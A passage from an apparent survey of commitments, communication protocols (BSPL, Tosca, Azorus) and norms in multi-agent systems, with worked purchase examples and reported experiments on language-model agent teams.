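| 0 | The seller offers the item for 10 | Created | Created |
| 3 | The bank transfers 10 | Detached, with shipment due before 8 | No change |
| 8 | The time for shipment runs out | Violated | Detached, with a refund due before 10 |
| 9 | The seller refunds 10 | No change | Discharged |

The transfer is large enough and comes before time 5, so it detaches OfferCom. Detachment occurs at time 3, the later of the offer at 0 and the transfer at 3, so shipment is due before 3 + 5 = 8. A shipment at time 7 would discharge the commitment, but one at exactly 8 would be late. If the seller has not shipped before 8, OfferCom is violated at time 8. This violation detaches RefundCom at the same moment, so the refund is due before 8 + 2 = 10. A seller that has not refunded the money before then also violates RefundCom.

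The same two commitments cover many sequences of events. Chopra and colleagues count 658 different complete runs of the accompanying protocol. For example, a trusting seller might ship at time 1, before any payment. Under their rules, OfferCom is discharged at once. Under the 2015 rules, it would not have been discharged until the payment, because the shipment deadline is counted from the time of payment.

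The example does not handle late or insufficient payments. If the transfer arrives at time 6, OfferCom has already expired, so the seller need not ship. The seller need not refund the money either, because only a violation of OfferCom triggers RefundCom. The same is true if the buyer pays 9 instead of 10. The designer would need to add a commitment by the seller to return such payments.

A late shipment causes a different problem. If the seller ships at time 9, it already owes a refund, but the protocol allows either a shipment or a refund, not both. The seller therefore can't send the refund and will violate RefundCom at time 10, even though the buyer has the goods. The buyer might be willing to release the seller, but Chopra and Singh left release and cancellation out of the 2015 version for brevity. These faults are in a short published example, not in the language, and anyone can find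 them by working through the times in the specification.

Commitments also do not prevent a deadlock in which the buyer waits for the goods and the seller waits for the money. The offer and the acceptance each created a commitment, and both then expire without being violated. Chopra and colleagues see this as a possible result of the agents' autonomy and not necessarily a problem. A buyer that trusts the seller, or has little at stake, can pay first.

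The queries work only if each payment carries the identifier of its order, because otherwise nobody can tell which commitment the payment detaches. The bank reports the transfer only to the seller, so the buyer's records may not yet show that the seller owes anything. The next section deals with such disagreements between debtor and creditor.

### Cancelling at will

Singh holds that a debtor may cancel a commitment at any time, without the creditor's consent. Nobody can force another owner's agent to perform, but the context group, such as a marketplace, can respond afterwards. If a tsunami destroys the factory and the merchant refunds the customer, the marketplace may accept the cancellation. If the merchant cancels because the price has risen, the marketplace may expel it or pursue it for fraud.

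The 1999 paper attached a cancellation policy to each commitment. A policy could forbid cancellation, allow it freely or allow it only under certain conditions. For instance, a caterer might be allowed to cancel an order for flowers only after the client has cancelled the wedding. The two positions are compatible if the policy determines whether a cancellation is legitimate, not whether the debtor is able to abandon the commitment.

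Letting agents cancel commitments freely is dangerous when other duties take effect only if those commitments are violated. Suppose a designer added to the Cupid purchase a cancel operation that simply ended OfferCom. A seller could take the buyer's 10 at time 3 and cancel at time 4. OfferCom would then never reach its violation at time 8, RefundCom would never be detached, and the seller could keep the money. The designer can prevent this by making cancellation after payment trigger the refund too. This agrees with Singh's test of compliance, under which a debtor complies only if it discharges every detached commitment, so cancelling a detached commitment is as much a failure to comply as violating one.

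### Commitments that cannot all be kept

The definition allows an agent to make commitments that cannot all be met. A seller with one camera can offer it to two buyers, and if both pay, the seller will violate at least one commitment.

It may even be reasonable for an agent to make more commitments than it can keep, as an airline does when it sells 120 tickets for 100 seats. If each passenger turns up independently with probability 0.8, the airline expects 96 people and can seat everyone who comes on about 85 per cent of flights. A theory that ruled out incompatible commitments would need a rule for deciding which 20 tickets were invalid. In Singh's theory, all 120 passengers have valid claims, and the airline compensates those it leaves behind.

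Some conflicts between commitments disappear if the commitments do not fall due at the same time. Burgess gives the example of promising ten parking spaces to twenty cars, which can work if the cars take turns. Other conflicts arise from roles, as when a manager is committed to making impartial decisions about the company's staff but one of the staff is the manager's son. Singh suggests that an agent may have to give up a role in such a case, but leaves open how to rank conflicting commitments by strength. A buyer is less able to spot a conflict than an outside analyst, because it normally cannot see what the seller has offered to others. The seller's commitment to give a refund protects the buyer.

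### Who answers after delegation

Under Singh's 1999 definition, delegation transfers a commitment to a new debtor, and either the new debtor or the context group performs the delegation. In Yolum and Singh's *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus*, the old debtor performs it instead. Their rule cancels the old commitment and creates one with the new debtor in its place. For example, a NetBill customer can send the payment order to a bank, which then becomes responsible for getting the money to the merchant.

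This rule puts the merchant at risk. If the bank fails to pay, the merchant no longer has a claim on the customer, so a dishonest customer could delegate its debts to an agent with no money. The rule also makes the bank a debtor before it has agreed to anything, which violates the basic principle of promise theory and fits poorly with Yolum and Singh's own requirement that only a debtor can create a commitment.

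The alternative is to keep the original commitment and add a second one. In the *Azorus* purchase, the buyer's instruction commits the bank to making the transfer within two time units, while any commitment the buyer has made to pay still stands. If the bank does nothing, the seller can still seek payment from the buyer. The published specification names the seller as the bank's creditor, but the accompanying text names the buyer. This difference affects who may release the bank from its commitment or complain about the bank.

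Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, tested linked commitments of this second kind on teams of language-model agents. An agent that delegates work opens a record with the required outcome, the test for completion, the permissions, the budget and the timing. The record binds the other agent only after that agent accepts it. Its nine possible statuses are close to those above, with "requested", "agreed" and "executing" added. The delegating agent still owes its own result to whoever gave it the task, so it must monitor the work, check the outcome and find a replacement if the other agent fails. For example, if A owes a client a report and delegates the data collection to B, which delegates a search to C, then B must deal with C's failure and A with B's, without a central coordinator that sees the whole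 chain.

The main experiments used teams of sixteen agents, all running either GPT-5.4 or the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The Claw-Eval benchmark has 300 tasks that require software services and other tools. The researchers divided the tools randomly among the agents so that none could finish a task alone. With GPT-5.4, teams using linked commitments scored 72.8 out of 100, against 66.5 for the best of ten other ways of organising the team. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.0 and 44.3. On a second benchmark of 105 workplace tasks, the lead was 7.5 points with GPT-5.4 and 1.9 with Qwen3-4B.

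Nguyen and colleagues also measured what the GPT-5.4 agents did when a tool or service failed. Agents with linked commitments reported every failure and changed their actions after 99 per cent of them, and 67 per cent of those changes solved or bypassed the problem. Under GPTSwarm, a method that optimises the connections among agents, the agents reported 95 per cent of failures and changed their actions after 95 per cent, but only 33 per cent of the changes solved or bypassed the problem. Under AutoGen, a framework based on conversations between agents, 64 per cent of the changes did so, but the agents reported only 74 per cent of failures. The comparison is approximate because each team of agents encountered its own set of failures.

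Explicit responsibility accounts for part of the lead. When the researchers removed the delegating agent's responsibility, the Claw-Eval score with GPT-5.4 fell from 72.8 to 60.4, and when they removed the responsibility of the agent doing the work, it fell to 50.4. The lead also depends on initially giving each task to all sixteen agents, which has little to do with commitments. When the researchers gave each task first to only the most relevant agent, the score fell to 61.5, below that of the best competitor.

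Another test supports settling responsibility in advance. The researchers applied the monitoring part of their method to logs of other teams' failed runs, to see whether it could identify which agent had gone wrong and how. With GPT-5.4, it scored 14.7 out of 100 for getting both right, and the best other system scored 8.1. Working out afterwards who was at fault is evidently still very hard for these models.

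The agents in these experiments shared a mission, and none had an owner who stood to gain from a breach. The delegating agent alone decided whether the work passed and updated the record. If the agents belonged to different firms, the delegating agent could reject satisfactory work to avoid paying for it, so the firms would need a third party to judge the result or a test that both could run.

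## Keeping commitments consistent when no record is shared

The timetable for the purchase treated every event as if all three agents saw it at once. In a decentralised system, each agent works out its commitments from the messages it has sent and received, and messages take time to arrive. Two agents can therefore disagree about what one owes the other even if both work properly and interpret every message the same way.

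### A cancellation that crosses a payment

*Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) gives the example of a bookseller that offers a book for $12, then cancels the offer just as the buyer pays.

| Event | Buyer's record | Seller's record |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's offer arrives | The seller owes the book if the buyer pays | The seller owes the book if the buyer pays |
| The buyer sends $12 | The seller owes the book | The seller owes the book if the buyer pays |
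| The seller sends a cancellation | The seller owes the book | The seller owes nothing |
| The payment reaches the seller | The seller owes the book | The seller owes nothing |
| The cancellation reaches the buyer | The seller owes the book | The seller owes nothing |

The buyer ignores the cancellation because it refers to a conditional offer, which the payment has already turned into an unconditional debt. The seller treats the payment as late because no offer was open when it arrived.

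Commitment alignment means that whenever a creditor infers a commitment from its messages, the debtor infers it too. The debtor may also infer commitments that the creditor does not, because a seller that thinks it owes a book the buyer doesn't expect does no harm.

The agents could avoid the race by acknowledging each message before acting on it. Chopra and Singh reject this because a debtor would then need the creditor's approval to cancel or even discharge a commitment. Instead, they use five principles to change what agents infer from messages. The principles rely on comparing the strength of commitments: C(*r*, *u*) is stronger than C(*s*, *v*) if *s* implies *r* and *u* implies *v*. For example, an offer of two books for $12 is stronger than an offer of one of them at the same price.

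- **Novel creation:** a message that creates a commitment has no effect if the same commitment or a stronger one has held before.
- **Complete erasure:** a cancellation or release also removes all weaker commitments, but has no effect while a strictly stronger one holds.
- **Accommodation:** after a cancellation or release, the agent treats the commitment as having held before, even if the message that creates it has yet to arrive.
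- **Notification:** the creditor must tell the debtor when a commitment is detached, and the debtor must tell the creditor when it is discharged.
- **Priority:** the parties agree beforehand whether a cancellation overrides a detachment or the reverse.

Under novel creation, if a buyer's rejection and the seller's repeat of the same offer cross in transit, the repeat has no effect, so both sides conclude that no offer stands. A seller that wants to try again must improve the offer or give its terms a new identifier.

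Giving either payment or cancellation priority settles whether the seller owes the book. If payment has priority, the seller must respond to the late payment by committing unconditionally to deliver. If cancellation has priority, the buyer must release the seller from its commitment. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either, but the choice matters to the buyer. If cancellation has priority, the agents agree that the seller owes no book, but the seller still has the $12, so the designer needs a separate commitment to return the money.

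Chopra and Singh prove that these rules keep agents aligned when all notifications have been sent and no message is in transit, provided that messages between any two agents arrive in the order sent. Chopra and Singh (2015) criticise their own conditions in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*. A busy system may never have a moment with no message in transit, and ordered delivery requires buffering, which is a burden in low-latency finance or on small devices. Unrelated purchases can also interfere with each other. If a buyer has paid for two books, the seller's two commitments together imply one stronger commitment to deliver both. A buyer that has to accept the cancellation of one book must release the combined commitment, and so also loses its claim to the other book.

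The 2015 version assigns every commitment to a transaction with its own identifier. A cancellation or release permanently ends all the commitments in that transaction and affects nothing outside it. The agents therefore don't need ordered delivery or priority rules, and they progress towards alignment as long as every message eventually arrives. However, a cancellation ends the seller's obligation even if the buyer has paid. It would also end a refund commitment in the same transaction, so the buyer would need other protection, such as a marketplace rule.

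### Messages that depend on information

Alignment rules determine what agents infer from their messages, but they do not rule out messages that make no sense, such as a refund of money nobody has paid. Information protocols rule out such messages without fixing the order of all the others. Singh introduced the main language for specifying these protocols, BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), in 2011.

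A BSPL protocol lists roles and messages. Each message has a sender, a receiver and some parameters, such as an item and a price. At least one parameter, usually an order number, is a key that identifies one enactment, or run, of the protocol. Within an enactment, every other parameter can have only one value. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) gives an example in which a buyer asks for a ball under ID 10. A quote for a hat would then be invalid under ID 10 but acceptable under ID 11.

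An agent's local state consists of the messages it has sent and received. Each parameter of a message has one of three markings, which determine when an agent may send the message:

- **in:** the sender must already have a value for the parameter in its local state.
- **out:** the sender must not have a value yet, and supplies one by sending the message.
- **nil:** the sender must not have a value, and the message does not supply one.

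An agent may send a message whenever its local state satisfies all the markings for that enactment, and it may receive messages in any order. For example, the nil marking suits a payment reminder, which a seller should be able to send only while it has no record of the payment.

The purchase protocol in Chopra and colleagues' work on Azorus needs only the other two markings:

| Message | Sender and receiver | in | out |
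|---|---|---|---|
| offer | Seller to buyer | None | Id (the key), Item, Price |
| accept | Buyer to seller | Id, Item, Price | Decision |
| instruct | Buyer to bank | Id, Price | Details |
| transfer | Bank to seller | Id, Price, Details | Payment |
| shipment | Seller to buyer | Id, Item, Price | Status |
| refund | Seller to bank | Id, Item, Payment | Amount, Status |

Suppose a seller has offered figs for 10 under Id 1 and jam for 100 under Id 2. It has received a transfer for the figs and an acceptance for the jam. It may ship either item, because it knows the item and price in both enactments. It may refund the payment for the figs but not for the jam, because it has no value for Payment under Id 2. It may also make a new offer under a new Id. The protocol thus prevents a refund before payment without an explicit rule ordering the two messages.

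### Where the 658 enactments come from

The purchase protocol has 658 maximal enactments. Each is a possible sequence of sending and receiving messages that continues until no agent has anything left to send. The count follows from the table of markings.

In 28 of the enactments, the seller refunds the money. After the buyer receives the offer, six events happen in a fixed order: the buyer instructs the bank, the bank receives the instruction, the bank transfers the money, the seller receives the transfer, the seller sends the refund, and the bank receives it. The buyer also sends an acceptance, which the seller then receives. These two events can fall anywhere among the six, so there are C(8, 2) = 28 ways to choose their positions.

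In the other 630 enactments, the seller ships. Now only four events concern the payment, and the two acceptance events can fall among them in C(6, 2) = 15 ways. If the buyer receives the offer before responding, that receipt and the six acceptance and payment events form a sequence of seven. The sending and receipt of the shipment message can fall anywhere among them, which gives 15 × C(9, 2) = 540 enactments. In the remaining enactments, the shipment message arrives before the offer, and the buyer learns the item and price from it and begins to respond. The offer then arrives after any one of the six acceptance and payment events, which gives 15 × 6 = 90 enactments.

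The number overstates how many commercial choices the agents have, since many of these enactments differ only in when a message arrives. But a programmer who tracks the conversation with a state machine must prepare each agent for every order in which it could observe the messages. The count leaves out enactments that stop early because an agent decides not to send a message, which the protocol permits.

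Chopra and colleagues' Tango tool can check whether such a protocol is safe and live before anyone writes an agent. A protocol is safe if no enactment can give one parameter two values, and live if every enactment can progress to completion. Tango saves time by treating equivalent orderings as one. For a simple protocol with a request, a payment and a shipment, this reduces 12 maximal enactments to one.

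### What a late shipment does

Shipment and refund exclude each other because both supply Status. Once the seller sends either message, its local state has a value for Status, so the seller can no longer send the other. This works without coordination because the seller sends both messages. If two agents could each supply the same parameter, they might do so at the same time. Chopra and colleagues include a faulty protocol in which the buyer's payment and the seller's shipment both supply a parameter called "paid", and Tango reports the protocol as unsafe.

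Deadlines belong to the commitments, not the protocol. When the shipping deadline passes, the seller's local state still has no value for Status, so the protocol lets the seller send either message. A seller that ships late therefore cannot avoid violating RefundCom, as in the timetable above.

A designer could let a late shipment discharge RefundCom too, which would favour the seller, or give the refund its own status parameter. With separate parameters, though, the seller could send both messages, and the buyer might receive both the goods and the money. The choice depends on who should bear the consequences of a late shipment, which a consistency check cannot determine.

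### Telling the other side

In the escrow sale described earlier, the customer pays a third party, and the merchant does not learn that its time to ship has started. To fix this, Tosca takes a BSPL protocol and a set of commitments written in Cupid, and produces a larger protocol with the notifications that the debtor and creditor need.

King and colleagues extend alignment to all five stages of a commitment. If the creditor infers that a commitment has been created, detached or violated, the debtor must be able to infer it too. If the debtor infers that the commitment has been discharged or has expired, the creditor must be able to infer that as well. Which agent must be able to match the other's inference depends on which one would otherwise expect too much.

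Tosca breaks each requirement down into the messages it depends on. When a party needs to know about a message it neither sends nor receives, Tosca adds a copy from the original sender. In the escrow sale, for example, the customer also sends the merchant a notice of payment. Exceptions need notices in both directions. If a shipment counts only when nobody reports damage, one party must be told about the shipment and the other about the damage report.

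In the ordinary purchase, the bank reports its transfer only to the seller, so the buyer's records may show an expired offer while the seller's show a debt. The definition counts these records as aligned with respect to detachment, since the creditor (the buyer) expects less than the debtor (the seller) owes. But a buyer without confirmation of the transfer is poorly placed to claim the goods. Tosca's rule for discharge would help here. The buyer needs to know about the transfer to work out whether the shipment was on time, so the bank would have to notify the buyer as well.

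King and colleagues prove that Tosca preserves safety and liveness, and that the agents can always reach alignment by sending further messages. The agents decide whether to send them. For example, if a shipper never forwards its delivery notice, the merchant doesn't learn of the delivery.

The proof also assumes that delays and differences between clocks do not change what the parties infer. King and colleagues suggest making time limits ten times longer than the largest delay or clock difference. By that rule, the five-second limits in the Azorus example would allow delays of about half a second, and the two-second limits about a fifth of a second. Such short limits would be tight on the Internet, but a real sale would probably allow days.

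### From specifications to agents

Azorus puts the two layers into a working agent. The developer supplies the commitments, the protocol and the agent's private decision rules, written in Jason, a language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans. The Azorus tool generates an adapter, which sits between the network and those decision rules. Whenever the agent sends or receives a message, the adapter does the following:

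1. It updates the local state and works out which messages the agent may now send.
2. It records the event with the current time.
3. It works out which commitments have been created, detached, discharged, violated or have expired.
4. It makes these results available to the agent's plans, which choose what to send.

Each agent has its own adapter, and there is no central store. Chopra and colleagues show why an agent needs both the protocol and the commitments. A seller with only the protocol might ship as soon as it sees a transfer, without noticing that the payment arrived after the offer had expired. If it had only the commitments, it might send a shipment and then also send a refund once the deadline passed.

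Having both layers does not guarantee sensible decisions. The published shipping plan checks that the item is in stock and that the commitment OfferCom is detached. In Azorus, a violated commitment remains detached, so a seller that runs this plan after the deadline could ship late and make the refund impossible. The programmer would have to add a check for the violation. Azorus also does not add notifications, and Chopra and colleagues suggest combining it with methods such as Tosca's.

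Two related tools, Orpheus and Kiko, handle protocols without commitments. Orpheus generates the protocol part of the adapter for Jason agents, and Azorus builds on it. Kiko does a similar job for agents written in Python. It gives the programmer partly completed messages, called forms, that the agent may send. If the programmer's code fills in both an acceptance and a rejection of the same quote, Kiko sends neither. Kiko can run over a network that loses or reorders messages, because agents can resend a message and receiving it twice has no further effect.

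### One shared record instead

Most of these difficulties disappear if the agents share one record. In JaCaMo, a platform that includes Jason, agents can coordinate through artifacts in their shared environment. 2COMM uses such artifacts for commitments. Agents take on roles in an artifact, which stores the social state and monitors whether the agents comply.

In the bookseller's case, the cancellation and the payment would both go to the artifact, which would process one before the other, so both parties would see the same result. King and colleagues accept that shared memory makes alignment trivial, but the parties still need clear rules about what each action means. If the artifact registers the cancellation first, for example, a rule must determine what happens to the payment.

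Using the artifact makes the agents depend on whoever runs it. That operator can delay or refuse actions, and a failure can stop every transaction. Competing firms may not agree on an operator. The agents' programs also refer to the artifact's operations, so changing the infrastructure means changing the programs.

*Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) aims to let a firm choose between a shared store and direct messages without rewriting its agents' reasoning. Programmers write an agent's decisions in terms of actions such as quoting or accepting, and an adapter carries out those actions through whichever option the firm chose. The firm might choose a shared store because regulators want to audit it, or direct messages because it needs to handle more traffic or tolerate failures. Peach uses a protocol language called Langshaw, which ranks the roles' authority over each piece of information.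 If the buyer and seller both try to set a price at the same time, the seller's quote succeeds, and the buyer may then accept at that price.

### The evidence on programming effort

*Evaluating the Benefits of Orpheus/BSPL for Iterative and Incremental Development in MAS* (Baldoni, 2026) compares Orpheus with plain Jason on a purchase that grows in four stages. The first version has an offer, an acceptance or refusal, a payment and a shipment. Later versions add a bank, refunds and receipts.

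| Agent | Final lines, Jason | Final lines, Orpheus | Lines added after the agent's first version, Jason | Lines added after the agent's first version, Orpheus | Existing lines changed, Jason | Existing lines changed, Orpheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 252 | 212 | 83 | 55 | 14 | 8 |
| Seller | 311 | 186 | 166 | 80 | 13 | 0 |
| Bank | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final Orpheus programs total 456 lines, 27 per cent fewer than the 627 in plain Jason. The difference is largest for the seller, which receives messages from both other agents. In plain Jason, a seller that expects the acceptance before the payment will get stuck if the payment arrives first, so the programmer needs extra plans for different orders. In Orpheus, the adapter handles message arrivals. Adding the bank required no change to the Orpheus seller.

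This evidence is modest because Baldoni helped to develop Orpheus and the comparison covers only one small protocol without commitments. It counts lines and plans, but not the hours independent programmers would need or the errors they would make. It also omits the effort of writing the protocol, which Baldoni concedes is not always easy to get right.

### Changing a deal that is under way

The rule that each parameter has one value keeps records consistent, but makes a deal harder to amend. Once an order has a delivery date, nobody can send a different date under the same key. The parties could start again under a new key, or the designer could add a revision number as a second key. Either way, someone has to decide what happens to the existing commitments.

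Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, study this problem in a case involving a buyer, a supplier and a logistics firm. The supplier has agreed to provide 90 units at 10 each, and the buyer will pay after inspecting and accepting them. A road closure then threatens the delivery date. The logistics agent proposes a later date, or faster transport for an extra fee. If the parties handle the change carelessly, the logistics firm may work to the new date while the buyer still measures lateness against the old one. The buyer's commitment to pay is also easy to overlook, because no payment is due until the buyer accepts the goods.

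Under a collaboration contract, the agreement has numbered versions and a ledger of commitments. Before a new version takes effect, the software takes every outstanding commitment from the ledger, including those whose conditions have not yet come true. The amendment must then assign each one to one of five outcomes:

- **Carry:** the commitment continues unchanged.
- **Discharge:** the debtor has already done what it owed.
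- **Excuse:** an agreed exception applies.
- **Breach:** the debtor has violated the commitment.
- **Waive:** an authorised party gives up the claim.

An amendment that omits the payment therefore fails, even if every agent likes the new delivery date. Each firm concerned must also confirm the exact text, including the list of outcomes. Any later edit invalidates the confirmations, and silence does not count as consent. The new version and all the outcomes take effect together, and until then the old version remains in force. In effect, the firms keep one logical record of their agreement, though the model does not specify where to store it.

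Wang and colleagues tested parts of this design in a simulated business with agents running Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small language model. They used five sets of 100 cases. In each set, 50 cases were lawful and 50 contained a trap, such as an amendment that left out a commitment. The agents attempted every case twice, once with all the safeguards and once with one or more removed. This made 1,000 runs of at most 37 rounds each. A run succeeded if the final ledger had the correct outcome for every commitment.

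The clearest benefit came from taking the list of outstanding commitments from the ledger instead of the proposal. The agents succeeded in 37 of the 50 trap cases (74 per cent) with this safeguard and 16 (32 per cent) without it. They succeeded in 30 of the 50 lawful cases with or without it. The safeguard apparently did more than block bad amendments at the end, because in 17 of the 24 trap cases that only the safeguarded agents got right, the other agents had already gone into a loop or stopped early.

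In another test, however, success on trap cases rose from 1 in 50 to 10 in 50 when the researchers removed the safeguard that keeps conditional commitments on the list before their conditions come true. This raises doubts about the design, because the buyer's payment in the road-closure case is such a commitment. The logs were not detailed enough to show whether the safeguard had blocked lawful progress or its removal had allowed unsafe shortcuts.

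The researchers retested both safeguards in 80 more runs. All 40 runs on conditional commitments failed, with or without the safeguard. The agents first asked for confirmation of the new freight charge in the buyer's name, although most of their proposals named the logistics firm as creditor. The software rejected the mismatch, and the simulation did not let the agents obtain a corrected confirmation. This explains the failures in the new runs, but not the earlier reverse result. The new runs also did not reproduce the ledger safeguard's advantage. Agents succeeded in 9 of 10 trap cases both with and without it, though the sample was small.

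None of the other three sets showed a clear difference. Wang and colleagues also compared their software with a version that split the same functions among separate modules. Over 477 cases, the two versions reached the correct result 53 and 54 times. In more than 90 per cent of runs on each version, the agents never attempted the action the case was designed to test.

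## Norms: obligations, prohibitions and permissions

The commitments in the purchase begin with a message from the debtor, such as the seller's offer. A marketplace also has rules, called norms, that apply to sellers before they have offered anything. Norms come in three basic kinds, which *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) describes as what must, may and should not be done. An obligation requires an agent to do something or keep a condition true, a prohibition requires it to refrain, and a permission leaves it free to act.

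Permission is the least clear of the three. An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if someone with authority has expressly allowed it. Suppose a marketplace has no rule about sellers telephoning buyers, and later bans these calls. A seller with only weak permission loses it at once, but a seller whose contract expressly allows calls can argue that it is exempt from the ban.

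### The parts of a norm and the life of an instance

In 2013, Sofia Panagiotidi and colleagues proposed a model in which each norm has six parts. In *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (2019), de Brito, Hübner and Boissier write each norm as a tuple ⟨α, *c*ₐ, *c*ₘ, *c*_d, *c*ᵣ, *c*ₜ⟩ and illustrate the model with a traffic rule.

| Part | What it does | In the red-light norm |
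|---|---|---|
| α, the addressee | Names the agent that must comply | Any driver |
| *c*ₐ, activation | Starts the duty | The agent is driving |
| *c*ₘ, maintenance | Must stay true while the duty lasts | The agent does not cross a red light |
| *c*_d, deactivation | Ends the duty | The agent is no longer driving |
| *c*ᵣ, repair | Makes up for a violation | The agent has paid the fine |
| *c*ₜ, timeout | Sets the latest moment for the repair | Time 500 |

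The tuple is a template. When a car sets off, a monitoring program fills in the driver's name to create a norm instance, which is in one of four states. Suppose three cars start driving at time 0.

| Car | What happens | State of the instance |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parks at 300 without crossing a red light | Active, then deactivated at 300 |
| B | Crosses a red light at 120 and pays the fine at 400 | Active, violated at 120, deactivated at 400 |
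| C | Crosses a red light at 120 and never pays | Active, violated at 120, failed at 500 |

Car C cannot avoid the fine by parking, because only the repair or the timeout ends a violated instance. Each instance records just one violation, however many red lights the car crosses. To count a second crossing, the monitor must create a new instance while the car is still driving, which the activation rule allows. A life cycle in which a repaired instance became active again would be more natural, but the model omits it because its norms are defined in linear temporal logic, which cannot express such a loop.

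The fixed timeout is a weakness of the example. A driver who crosses a red light at 499 has one unit of time to pay, and the norm gives no sensible deadline to a driver who crosses at 600. Counting the time from the violation would be better.

The same form can express a duty to act by a deadline. If a rule requires sellers to ship within five days of payment, payment activates the norm and shipment deactivates it. The maintenance condition is that the order is not overdue. A refund repairs a violation, and the timeout could come fourteen days after the violation. A late shipment would repair the violation only if the designer added it to the repair condition.

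The monitor treats anything it has no record of as false, so a driver who has paid a fine will end up in the failed state if nobody recorded the payment. The model also assumes one up-to-date picture of the world, which the buyer, the seller and the bank do not have.

### Norms owed to somebody

The red-light norm applies to the driver but doesn't specify anyone to whom the driver owes anything. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013), Singh instead defines every norm as a relation between two parties, a subject, on whom the norm focuses, and an object, with an organisation that provides the context. Like a commitment, each norm also has an antecedent and a consequent. Singh developed the scheme for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, teachers and others share instruments and data. The participants are peers,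 so none can give the others orders.

The scheme has five types of norm. Later sections cover two of them, sanctions and powers. For the other three, the outcome depends on whether the antecedent and the consequent are true when the norm ends.

| Type | Example | Satisfied if | Violated if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A borrower will return an instrument within an hour if the owner asks for it | The consequent is true | The antecedent is true and the consequent false |
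| Authorisation | A colleague may use an instrument between 7 and 9 p.m. | Both are true | The consequent is true and the antecedent false |
| Prohibition | A borrower may not change an instrument's firmware | The antecedent is true and the consequent false | Both are true |

An authorisation in this sense combines a permission to act under certain conditions with a ban on acting outside those conditions, so the colleague violates the authorisation by using the instrument at noon.

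When a norm is owed to a particular party, it is clear who may complain and who may waive the duty. An owner who no longer cares about the firmware can release the borrower from the prohibition. Nobody in particular can waive a rule addressed to everyone. Singh's scheme can still express general rules, because an agent that takes on a role also takes on its norms, and can owe these to the organisation itself. A ban on sharing data with outsiders then becomes one prohibition for each user. But the scheme seems to leave out agents that never join. An agent that copies a marketplace's price list without joining has no role there, so the marketplace's norms don't apply to it.

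### Whether norms or commitments come first

In the 2013 scheme, a commitment is one kind of norm, whereas in 1999 Singh had defined norms in terms of commitments. He analysed "agent *x* ought to bring about *p*" as a commitment C(*x*, *G*, *G*, *p*), in which *x* is a member of the group *G*, and *G* is both creditor and context. The agent cannot cancel, delegate or assign the commitment, but the group can release the agent, which is how exceptions arise.

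The norms of a society are metacommitments, or commitments about other commitments. For example, help desk staff may have a commitment to the group to take on a new commitment whenever a member asks for help. An agent that does the same out of personal policy is not following a norm, and nobody has grounds to complain if it stops.

This reduction is simple, since one kind of record and one test of compliance cover both promises and rules. But it fits the marketplace's refund rule poorly. The rule protects the buyer, yet the creditor is the marketplace, so the marketplace could release a seller from the duty without asking the buyer. A separate commitment from the seller to the buyer would solve this, but the designer would have to add it.

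Nicoletta Fornara, Marco Colombetti and their co-authors treat norms as rules that create commitments. An obligation is a commitment to act, and a prohibition is a commitment not to act. In *Artificial institutions* (Fornara, Viganò and colleagues, 2007), a norm consists of a triggering event, a condition, a set of agents and an operation on commitments. Under one norm for an English auction, the system checks at the start time whether at least two participants have registered. If so, it creates a commitment for the auctioneer to open the auction within a set time. The auctioneer owes this commitment to the institution, which the system represents as an agent.

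Viganò, Fornara and Colombetti (2005), in *An Operational Approach to Norms in Artificial Institutions*, argue that a norm cannot be a commitment because a norm applies to a role, whereas a commitment binds an individual. Strictly speaking, agents fulfil or violate the commitments a norm creates, not the norm itself, which makes it possible to count breaches. If the refund rule applies to twelve failed orders and the sellers repay nine of the buyers, the record contains one norm, twelve commitments and three violations.

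Permissions are harder to fit into this approach. Viganò and colleagues define a permission as the absence of any commitment to do the action or to refrain from it. A seller committed to shipping would then have no permission to ship. Fornara and colleagues avoided this by counting an action as permitted if no commitment forbids it. Institutional acts, such as opening an auction, also need an authorisation. Their definition covers only weak permission, and they left strong permission for later work.

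A third option is to keep norms and commitments separate, as Gürcan and Challenger (2026) do in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, which proposes a design for agents built on language models. Norms specify what is permitted, expected or forbidden, while commitments are obligations that an agent has explicitly undertaken. Both can be stored outside the language model, and the agent gives the model the relevant entries each time it deliberates. The separation reflects a difference in origin, but Gürcan and Challenger have not tested the design experimentally.

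Commitments and norms can become inconsistent when they are recorded separately. Suppose a seller has committed to shipping within five days, and a marketplace norm requires the same. The buyer goes on holiday and releases the seller from the deadline. This ends the commitment, but the norm still applies, so the seller will violate it by shipping later as the buyer asked. The designer has to connect the two, for instance by rewriting the norm so that it requires sellers to keep their outstanding commitments.

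Rules that create commitments seem the most workable choice for a marketplace, because the general rule stays separate from the individual cases. Fornara and colleagues make the institution the creditor of every commitment that a norm creates, but it would help if the refund rule named the buyer instead, so that the buyer could claim the money or waive it.

### Duties that follow a breach

Some duties take effect only when an agent has broken another one. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how badly standard deontic logic copes with them. His puzzle can be adapted to the purchase:

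1. The seller ought to ship the order.
2. It ought to be that if the seller ships, it sends a notice beforehand.
3. If the seller does not ship, it ought not to send a notice.
4. The seller does not ship.

The four statements are consistent, and none follows from the others. Let *s* stand for "the seller ships", *n* for "the seller sends a notice" and O for "it ought to be that". A natural translation is O(*s*), O(*s* → *n*), ¬*s* → O(¬*n*) and ¬*s*. In standard deontic logic, however, the first two imply O(*n*), and the last two imply O(¬*n*). So the seller ought both to send the notice and not to send it, which is a contradiction in this logic.

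Changing the translation does not help, because one statement then follows from another, while the English statements are independent. If the third statement becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*n*), it follows from O(*s*). If the second becomes *s* → O(*n*), it follows from the fact that the seller doesn't ship.

A monitoring program can avoid the contradiction because it only has to work out which rules a completed history breaks and does not need to derive duties from other duties.

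| Does the seller ship? | Does it send a notice first? | What it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
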